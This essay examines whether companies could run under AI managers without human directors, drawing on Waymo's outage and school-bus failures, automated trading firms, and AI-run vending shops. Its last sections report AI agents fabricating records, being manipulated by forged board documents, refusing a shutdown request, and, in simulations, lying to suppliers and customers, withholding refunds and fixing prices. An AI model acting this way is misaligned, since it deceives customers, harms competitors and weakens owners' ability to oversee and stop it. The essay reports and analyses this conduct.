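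A small increase in demand can produce such a backlog quickly. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. They can keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 every minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue then will wait more than four minutes, probably in the middle of a junction.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the part of the city without power during the worst of the outage. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car can stop several times, so the number of cars may be lower. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders had to move two more. At least three cars got in the way of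 emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. A 911 dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders spent 53 minutes on hold.

Each car had mostly done what its designers intended by stopping when unsure and asking for help. The trouble came from so many cars doing this at once. In Perrow's terms, the fleet was more tightly coupled than it looked, because thousands of separate cars relied on one small pool of people. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Assistance that handles each car separately is badly suited to this. According to Fortune, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, called the episode a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

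The timing supports him. The power cuts began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., almost five hours after the first cuts. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, needed someone who could give an order to the whole fleet. He said that he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that the company complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

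Software could make this decision too, if somebody thought of it in advance. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional outages, and Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said the company can now send instructions to the fleet so that cars at dark traffic lights need not contact an assistant. This should help in the next power cut, but it may not help in an earthquake that also brings down the phone network, because the cars could not receive the instructions.

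Waymo admitted the disruption and apologised for it, so it behaved much better afterwards than Cruise had. But at a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many vehicles each remote operator covered. City departments also asked Waymo to connect its software to their emergency-zone alerts, and its representative could not commit to that in the meeting.

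### The school buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo cars running software introduced on 20 August 2025 sometimes broke this rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* begins its chronology on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo found that case through its own monitoring. By December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

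Waymo had updated the software in all the affected cars by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). On 10 December the company notified NHTSA of a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of the software update and a report to the regulator, so no car had to go back to a workshop.

The update did not end the problem. The Austin school district had video from 1 December of a Waymo car passing a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a later case. On 12 January 2026, a car with no passenger approached a bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street. The car correctly stopped, and its software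 sent an assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed the bus.

Markey's office cites this case as evidence against the industry's claim that cars will reject dangerous advice, and it is a strong counterexample. The office also asks whether the assistant had an American licence. The NTSB places the assistant in Novi, Michigan, so the mistake did not come from one of the centres in the Philippines. It is more troubling that the car would have been safer without human help. The software had made a correct decision and reversed it because of the assistant's response, although companies usually present assistants as an extra layer of protection.

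The first failures were in driving, and the January one was in assistance. Waymo's management, rather than the driving software or the assistants, decided to keep the service running during school hours. The school district had asked Waymo to halt operations until it could be sure its cars would obey the law, and a district official said the company had refused despite numerous requests, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another car passed a stopped bus on 25 March.

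### Posts that the law requires people to fill

In California, the Public Utilities Commission and the DMV share control over permits for driverless cars. State rules also require companies to have people in certain jobs. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it trains its remote assistants as section 227.38(f) of the DMV's regulations requires. A 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes the dispatcher waited during the power cut.

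Federal rules are less extensive. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. NHTSA sets training and reporting requirements for Zoox, but as conditions of an exemption that lets the company demonstrate its vehicles. Any manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and carry out a recall. The agency addressed its June letter about construction zones to an individual at Waymo, which suggests how much federal oversight relies on having a person to contact.

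A company could meet all these duties with software as its manager. An AI manager could hire a call centre to answer the hotline within 30 seconds and a contractor to train the assistants. The company would then have human workers but no human managers. A phone operator, for example, could tell a fire captain how to move a car but would have no authority to withdraw the fleet from a neighbourhood.

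When regulators ask questions, they get closer to the people in charge. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference in January 2026, the Public Utilities Commission questioned a Waymo representative about the power cut, and he gave few numbers. Software could have supplied the numbers more easily, but it could not have promised, on its own authority, that the company would hire more staff or keep its cars away from fires. The commission and the city wanted commitments as well as information, and only someone who controls the budget can make such commitments.

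### What "safe, profitable rides" leaves open

For a single ride, this goal covers nearly everything the people involved want. The passenger wants to arrive quickly and unhurt, the company wants the fare, and other people on the street want the car not to hit them. These aims support each other over time, because a company with a poor safety record loses passengers and may lose its permit, as Cruise did. McNamara reports that in Waymo's first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that figure holds up, the business has already achieved much of the intended safety.

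But the goal of being "safe" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and more caution can create other dangers. Waymo introduced confirmation checks at dark signals to reduce the risk of a bad crossing. During the power cut, the same checks left cars standing in the road and delayed emergency crews. After the update, cars will cross more often without confirmation, so fewer should get stuck, but a wrong decision is more likely to go uncorrected. Someone has to decide how to weigh delayed ambulances against collisions.

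The school buses raise the same question about money. Suppose Waymo took 200 cars off the road for two hours every school day and lost $25 per car per hour. The pause would cost $10,000 a day. If the company valued a child's life at $10 million, the pause would pay for itself only if it reduced the daily chance of a child's death by at least 1 in 1,000. Twenty or so illegal passes are too few to show whether the real chance is above or below that. A program can do this calculation once it has the $10 million figure and an estimate of the risk, but neither follows from a goal of providing profitable rides. Parents might also reject the calculation and say that a company should not run cars that break this law.

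The goal also doesn't specify whom to serve. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Software could rank every district in the country by expected profit, but a company that followed the ranking would tend to leave out places with few passengers or long empty drives, including some where people have no other transport. The company may be entitled to do this, but a city that grants access to its streets may want something in return.

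Even the number of completed rides can make the business look better than it is. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Some empty driving is unavoidable, since a car has to reach its next customer. The company pays for the electricity and tyre wear, but not for the time other drivers lose in the extra traffic. Keeping spare cars circling so that nobody waits more than three minutes may therefore benefit the fleet's passengers and owner while making the streets worse for everyone else. The owner could add a penalty for empty miles to the software's goal, but would have little commercial reason to do so unless the city charged for those miles.

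## Automated trading firms

A trading firm has a simpler goal than a robotaxi company because it aims only for profit and doesn't have to carry passengers or avoid blocking streets. If a narrow goal were enough to make directors unnecessary, trading firms should be among the first companies to run without them. Software already chooses many of their trades, but people still decide how much money the software may risk and when it must stop.

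### From forecast to order

Quantitative trading firms use computer models to choose their trades. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes two teams at a typical firm. A research team turns data into forecasts, for example that a share will rise 1% by Friday. An execution team turns the forecasts into orders and tries to buy without pushing the price up too far. Software can do much of both teams' work.

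In Griffin's *No humans required* (2017), the San Francisco company Sentient Technologies described its own trading system. The system created a large random population of digital traders, tested them on past share prices and combined the best into a new generation. After thousands of generations, the company could use the resulting traders with real money. Babak Hodjat, the chief science officer, said the system wrote its own strategy and specified what to buy, how much, what type of order to use and when to exit. The company could adjust certain risk settings, but otherwise the system ran without human help.

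Those settings matter because a fund that doubles its borrowing to trade on the same forecasts roughly doubles both its gains and its losses. People at Sentient also found the private investors whose money the system traded.

When the Hong Kong company Aidyia launched its fund in 2016, its chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, told Wired for *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund*, "If we all die, it would keep trading." Each day several AI programs studied prices, economic data and company accounts, made their own predictions and voted on what to do. People still modified the system when necessary. Goertzel was also talking only about trading. An investor who wanted to withdraw money, or a broker with a question about the account, would still have needed a person to deal with.

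Sentient's fund lasted less than two years. Bloomberg's *AI Hedge Fund Is Said to Liquidate After Less Than Two Years* reports that it managed under $100 million, gained 4% in 2017 and had made nothing the next year when the firm decided to close it. A program that only searches for profitable trades would have kept searching instead of closing the fund. Aidyia's fate is less clear. Goertzel reported a 2% gain on the first day, but one day's return is not evidence of skill. LittleSis' database entry *Aidyia* lists the company as active with two current team members, but does not establish that its fund still trades.

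Both companies faced the problem that a pattern in share prices tends to disappear once enough traders exploit it. A taxi company largely avoids this problem, since a route to the airport still works after rivals learn it. Because profitable patterns tend to disappear, Ben Carlson, an investment writer whom Griffin quotes, doubted that AI could keep winning. Goertzel accepted the risk and planned to move to other methods if competitors copied Aidyia's. A trading firm's goal can therefore stay narrow while its task keeps changing, and someone has to decide which new methods and markets are worth paying for.

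### A clean record from a losing strategy

Sentient's investors could see that its returns were poor. A much worse strategy can look excellent for years. Suppose one earns $0.1 million on a normal day but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $200 million. Its average daily result, in millions of dollars, is

0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 200 ≈ −0.1.

The strategy loses about $100,000 a day on average. But the chance of getting through a 250-day trading year without the big loss is 0.999^250, or about 78%. If 100 firms used the strategy independently, about 78 would finish the year with a profit of $25 million and no losing days. Software that allocated money based on last year's profit would give more to this strategy, and so might a human manager with a yearly bonus.

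Knowing the true odds would expose this strategy, but it would not always settle whether to use a strategy. If the chance of the big loss were 1 in 4,000 each day, the strategy would earn about $50,000 a day on average, but a firm with $200 million of capital would have a 6% chance each year of losing all of it. An investor with small stakes in a hundred unrelated firms might accept that risk, while a founder with everything in this one firm might refuse it. Both want profit, so an instruction to maximise profit does not specify whose risk tolerance the software should follow.

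Limited liability makes the choice even harder, as it did for the uninsured taxi. A firm using the 1-in-1,000 strategy might have only $50 million because its owners withdraw the profits as it earns them. The strategy would then earn the firm about $50,000 a day on average, while creditors and trading partners would bear the other $150 million of a big loss. The same conflict arises for any firm with less than about $100 million at stake.

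Someone must therefore decide how to treat rare losses. The firm could cap its positions, hold more capital or refuse any strategy whose worst loss it couldn't cover. Software can enforce these rules, but the firm can't tell from past profits how strict they should be. The owners may be the wrong people to decide this, since others would bear part of the loss.

### Language models with trading accounts

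Sentient and Aidyia built systems specifically for trading. Since 2025, several groups have instead run contests in which large language models, general-purpose systems that learn mainly from text, manage trading accounts. These contests come closer to testing whether someone could give an AI agent money and a goal and then leave it alone.

In the first season of its Alpha Arena contest, described in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the AI research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and one goal, to maximise profit. The models traded contracts on the prices of six cryptocurrencies and could borrow to increase their bets. Every two or three minutes, software sent each model the latest prices and other market figures, but no news, and carried out its instructions.

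Claude Sonnet 4.5 was up 23% on 20 October 2025, a little over two days after it began trading in a tournament of six AI models. Its three open positions were worth about $91,000, more than seven times the value of its account, so a 14% fall in all three would have wiped out the account. By the end of the tournament it had lost 42% of its money, according to the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Together, the six models started with $60,000 and ended with about $42,300.

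In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models traded with real money on Kalshi, where people bet on events, and nobody could override the models' decisions. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a third contest, Agentic Trader, in which ten models traded mainly currencies.

| Contest | Starting money per model | Length | Reported results |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | $10,000 | Just over two weeks, ending 3 November 2025 | Two gained, four lost; +22% to −59% |
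| Prediction Arena, first group | $10,000 | Eight weeks, January to March 2026 | Losses include −20% for a Grok model and −16% for GLM-4.7 |
| Agentic Trader | $100,000 | Six weeks from April 2026 | +9.9% to −15.1% |

Even the final balances are uncertain. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss, the largest in Alpha Arena, at 63%, while ForkLog puts it at 59%.

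The rankings are weak evidence of skill. DeepSeek's model came second in Alpha Arena, while a later version came last in Agentic Trader. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen won both, but if all ten models in the second contest had been equally good, Qwen would still have had a 1-in-10 chance of winning it. Nof1 warns that its sample was small and its test short. It also found that apparently trivial changes to the instructions greatly changed how the models traded, so whoever writes the instructions has a good deal of control over the business.

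Using simulated money avoids some of the cost of a longer test. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) used it for a US share-trading contest that began in November 2025. But simulation can overstate a trader's performance. In Prediction Arena, every simulated order went through, while real orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price.

Repeated tests on past data give better evidence. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran six models 91 times through three periods in the American stock market: a rally, a long decline and a crash. Wang showed the models each headline only after it was published, and checked for signs that they were using knowledge of the future. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used to generate its answers ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If a contest runs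 each model only once, observers could easily mistake a gap that size for skill.

Wang then found that general market movements and common investing styles accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. The remainder, called alpha, was not statistically significant in any of the 91 runs. The shares the models chose did no better than randomly chosen shares from the same sector. An owner could have bought the same exposure with a cheap index fund.

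*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the work of a research team. Nine leading models wrote programs to rank Chinese shares, received feedback on 2022 and 2023, and then had to commit to one strategy for 2024, which they had not seen. The test deducted trading costs, including the effect of the models' own orders on prices. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but none of the nine beat a portfolio with the same amount in every share. One year in one country is a small sample too, and specialised systems may do better. Still, these results give an owner little reason to entrust a fund to a general-purpose model.

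### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Even a trading firm with a good strategy can fail because of an error in ordinary software. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in a program that mainly sent orders to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

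The program, called SMARS, took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. Knight had stopped using Power Peg, one of the program's functions, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it when a parent order was full. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg back on, it would now keep sending child orders after the parent was full.

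In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, but reused the marker that had switched the old function on. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

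At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost the firm money. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, the seven updated servers handled the new programme's orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused marker started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

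When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that Knight used for trades it could not match to an order. The account mixed trades from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. At one point, they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders started it there as well.

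In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. Its eventual loss came from these unwanted positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%. As a result, some other investors got better prices and some got worse ones.

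### What directors could have changed

A board could have done almost nothing once the market opened. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, the account holding them passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. This was a tightly coupled system in Perrow's sense, and even technicians who knew the software made the failure worse.

Only an automatic stop could have acted in time. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic stops that shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. But Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to any system that could block orders. The directors could have required that connection months earlier without understanding the Power Peg code.

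Knight's directors could also have asked more about an earlier accident. In October 2011, Knight used made-up data in a weekend test of its emergency systems. One trading desk kept using the data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added a step to a checklist, but did not broadly check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. A director who asked which other programs could trade by accident, and what would stop them, might well have led the firm to examine SMARS.

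A check by a second technician might have prevented the failure. Even if such a check prevented a $460 million loss in only one software release out of 10,000, it would be worth $46,000 per release, far more than an hour or two of a technician's time costs.

But directors usually see reports, and Knight's were reassuring. Its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. For months, the firm's written description of its controls left out entire trading desks. According to the shareholder who sued Blue Bell, the listeria reports never reached that company's board. Knight's board, by contrast, could have read every compliance report and concluded that the firm was safe.

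An AI manager might have done better at several of these jobs. It could have compared the code on all eight servers in seconds and read all 97 emails without tiring. Deciding to spend money guarding against a danger that had never appeared in the accounts would have been harder, unless its goal or instructions gave it a reason to look for such dangers.

After the loss, Knight also faced decisions that no automatic stop could make. It held billions of dollars in unwanted shares and had problems with its net capital, the financial cushion that regulators require brokers to hold. In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. Allen said a board must decide matters such as mergers and changes in capital for itself.

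### A signature and a way to stop

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that exceed limits on credit or capital. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and each year the chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

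In March 2012, five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than what the rule requires. He did not notice the difference. He and the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements for him believed that the controls complied, and none of them had discovered the missing controls.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). This was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the penalty can have given it little extra reason to avoid such an accident. Certification may be a stronger incentive for an executive who fears personal consequences, and it gives investigators someone to question. But Knight's case suggests that a signature protects the market only if the person signing has tested the claim.

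An automated fund with no human directors could still depend on a human's signature. The market access rule also covers customers who direct their own trades through a broker's connection. A fund trading this way would have to stay within the broker's limits, and the broker's chief executive would have to certify the controls. The broker has reason to be careful, because it may have to pay if the fund can't. Its role resembles that of the insurer in Armour and Eidenmüller's proposal. However, a fund could divide its trades among several brokers, each of which would see only part of the risk.

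In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale also concludes from the case that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Benedict (2025), in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, imagines an AI-run trading organisation that buys up companies, and proposes a "kill switch" that regulators could use when such an organisation's trades threaten the wider market.

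Stopping trading can itself be risky. Sentient's fund matched bets on rising prices with bets on falling ones, so that its gains and losses from a general rise or fall would largely cancel out. Suppose such a fund has bought $100 million of one bank's shares and is about to bet $100 million on a fall in another's. If a control blocks all new orders at that moment and bank shares then fall 10%, the fund loses $10 million that the second trade would have recovered. The designers must decide whether the control should block every order or only those that increase the risk, and whether it should also sell what the fund already holds. After a halt, somebody must decide when trading can safely resume.

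### Programs that learn to collude

Limits and stop controls deal with losses, but they are much less useful when software profits at other people's expense. Dou and colleagues show how trading programs could learn to do that without anyone at the firm intending it.

In each round of the model, a new asset trades, and its true value becomes known at the end. A few informed traders know the value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A third group buys when the price is below the asset's usual value and sells when it is above, without trying to learn from the price. A market maker, who stands ready to trade with everyone, sees the total orders and sets the price.

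The informed traders face a conflict that a simpler example can show. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If one trader buys *x* thousand shares and a rival buys *y* thousand, the first trader's profit in thousands of dollars is

(12 − *x* − *y*) × *x*.

If both buy 4,000 shares, each earns $16,000, and neither can do better by changing its own order. If both buy only 3,000, each earns $18,000, because they push the price up less. But either one could then switch to 4,000 and earn $20,000, while the other's profit would fall to $15,000. Both therefore earn more by buying 3,000, as long as something keeps each from switching. The price is then less accurate for everyone else, ending up $6 below the true value instead of $4.

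Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if the traders earn more than they would by competing and each could gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating from it. They measure the strength of collusion as the share of the gap between competitive and cartel profits that the traders capture. In the example, profits of $17,000 each would give a score of one half.

They then replaced the informed traders with programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much each order size will earn in each situation. The situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's true value. The program usually picks the order with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each trade, it updates one entry in the table:

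new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation).

Here *α* is the weight the program gives to its latest experience, and *ρ* is the weight it gives to future profit. The programs do not communicate, and nobody tells them that they have rivals. They still learned to earn profits above the competitive level across a wide range of simulated markets, in two ways.

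The first works when there is little noise trading and many investors ignore the information in prices. The last price is then a fairly good sign of whether every trader limited its orders. The programs learn to place small orders after a small price movement and large orders after a large one. A trader that places larger orders than the others therefore sets off a period of fierce competition, which wipes out its gain. Economists described this kind of punishment among human-run firms in the 1980s.

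When prices are too noisy for that, the programs can end up in much the same place through bad luck. Suppose one program correctly estimates that an order for 4,000 shares earns $16,000 and one for 3,000 earns $15,000, given a rival that buys 4,000. Let *α* be 0.1 and ignore future profits. A surge of noise buying then lifts the price by another $15, so the program buys 4,000 shares and loses $44,000. Its estimate for that order falls to

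0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−44) = 10,

or $10,000. The program switches to 3,000 shares and rarely tries 4,000 again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. An equally large stroke of good luck would raise the estimate to $22,000, but the program would then keep placing that order, and its later results would bring the estimate back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. If the rival learns the same lesson, both buy 3,000 shares and each earns $18,000.

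Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less accurate and made it harder to trade without moving them. In both, collusion was stronger when there were fewer informed traders. Less noise strengthened the first mechanism but weakened the second, so a regulator could not eliminate both just by reducing noise.

These are simulations, and the programs in them know the asset's true value exactly, which no real trader does. The number of informed traders also stays fixed during a simulation, while unusually high profits in a real market would attract competitors. But Dou and colleagues say that firms widely use Q-learning, the method used in the simulations, and that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on the same family of learning methods.

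Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs made no secret agreement and intended nothing wrong. This is a fair point about the word's ordinary meaning, but the harm to other traders is the same whatever the behavior is called. The word matters more in court. According to Dou and colleagues, courts applying competition law look for communication or shared intent, and these programs have neither. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators are interested in the research and that the SEC is developing AI tools to detect unusual trading.

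A human board would not easily notice this either. Directors can forbid staff to discuss prices with competitors and search the firm's messages for violations, but the programs would leave no such messages. The directors could have engineers run the software against copies of itself in a simulated market and compare its profits with the competitive level. After seeing the results, the directors might decide to give up some of the firm's profit, so shareholders would have little reason to ask for the test.

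## Shops and vending machines run by AI agents

A trading program mostly places orders, but a shopkeeper has to find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and keep the shelves full. Since 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, have given agents nearly all of these jobs at once. The vending machines run by agents eventually made a profit, but the larger shops still lose money. People still sign the leases and employ the staff.

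### A fridge in an office

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent nicknamed Claudius ran it for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claudius was a version of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

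Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It had to email Andon Labs' staff for physical work such as restocking the fridge. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius then announced that it would end discount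 codes, but was offering them again within days.

A careless human could have made any of those mistakes, but others were stranger. For a time Claudius told customers to send money to a nonexistent account. On 31 March it reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. After customers objected, it wrote a note about a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff had supposedly explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic confirms that no such meeting took place. The false note is more worrying than the promise to deliver in person, because directors and owners depend on a company's records to find out what its managers have done.

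### An AI chief executive

Anthropic published a follow-up in December, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). In this phase Claudius ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item, track its orders and collect payment in advance. It still had to check with a human before buying anything. The business, which Claudius had named Vendings and Stuff, expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

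Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. Seymour set sales targets and ruled on requests to spend money or treat customers leniently. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 20% discount on a $10 T-shirt costs the shop $2, while a refund costs it the full $10. Seymour turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic suspects that this happened despite Seymour's management.

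Claudius and Seymour used the same underlying model, so Seymour had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. A company that replaced its board with a second copy of its AI manager could expect the same result. Anthropic got better results from two more mundane changes. It required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and it gave custom merchandise to a separate agent with its own tools.

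The agents remained easy to mislead about the law and who was in charge. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until a staff member told them that a 1958 law bans such deals. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a dubious vote on the chief executive's name, it announced that an employee called Mihir had become chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to restore Seymour to the role.

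Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Among other tactics, the reporters forged a document in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit, and Seymour eventually accepted it. An AI manager that answers to a board needs a reliable way to recognise the board's instructions, such as a separate channel that customers cannot use.

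A later agent did better against forgery. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested it in 2026, and that it rejected a fake letter on hotel notepaper. It also refused when one of them asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. This may have been the right answer to a prankster, but it means an owner needs an off switch that works even if the agent refuses.

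### A simulated year

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine. Unlike a real shop, the simulation can be rerun to find out whether a success was luck. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The model starts with $500, and its score is the money it has after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

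The first three scores in the table come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The fourth, which TechFeed reports, led the rankings in July 2026.

| Model or strategy | Balance after one year |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | $11,182 |
| Strong human strategy, as Andon Labs estimates it | about $63,000 |

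The best score rose by about 40% in five months, but it is still less than a fifth of the human figure, which is an estimate rather than a score a person has achieved in the test. The average can also hide a failed run. Four runs that ended with $14,000 and one that ended with nothing would average $11,200, but the risk of ending with nothing matters a great deal to an owner with only one shop.

### What the bank balance leaves out

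The Vending-Bench instructions tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year, and Opus 4.6 took them literally. Andon Labs' list of its conduct, reproduced in Inc., includes lying to suppliers about exclusive deals, lying to customers about refunds and exploiting a desperate competitor. When a customer wanted a refund for an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed and then kept the money because "every dollar matters", according to TechRadar. Inc. describes a $3.50 refund that the model offered and then reconsidered.

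In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Opus 4.6 arranged with a rival to fix the price of bottled water.

Newer models did not consistently behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better but performed worse. It turned down a chance to raise prices jointly because this was "risky and probably against the rules". It seemed to fear punishment, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also by Andon Labs, the later Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote to bargain with a supplier and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock. It was the only model in Andon Labs' Arena contest to propose price-fixing, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's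 other business simulations.

Opus 5, which earned the highest score in the solo test, behaved no better in the Arena. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it made up quotes and broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had said days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models.

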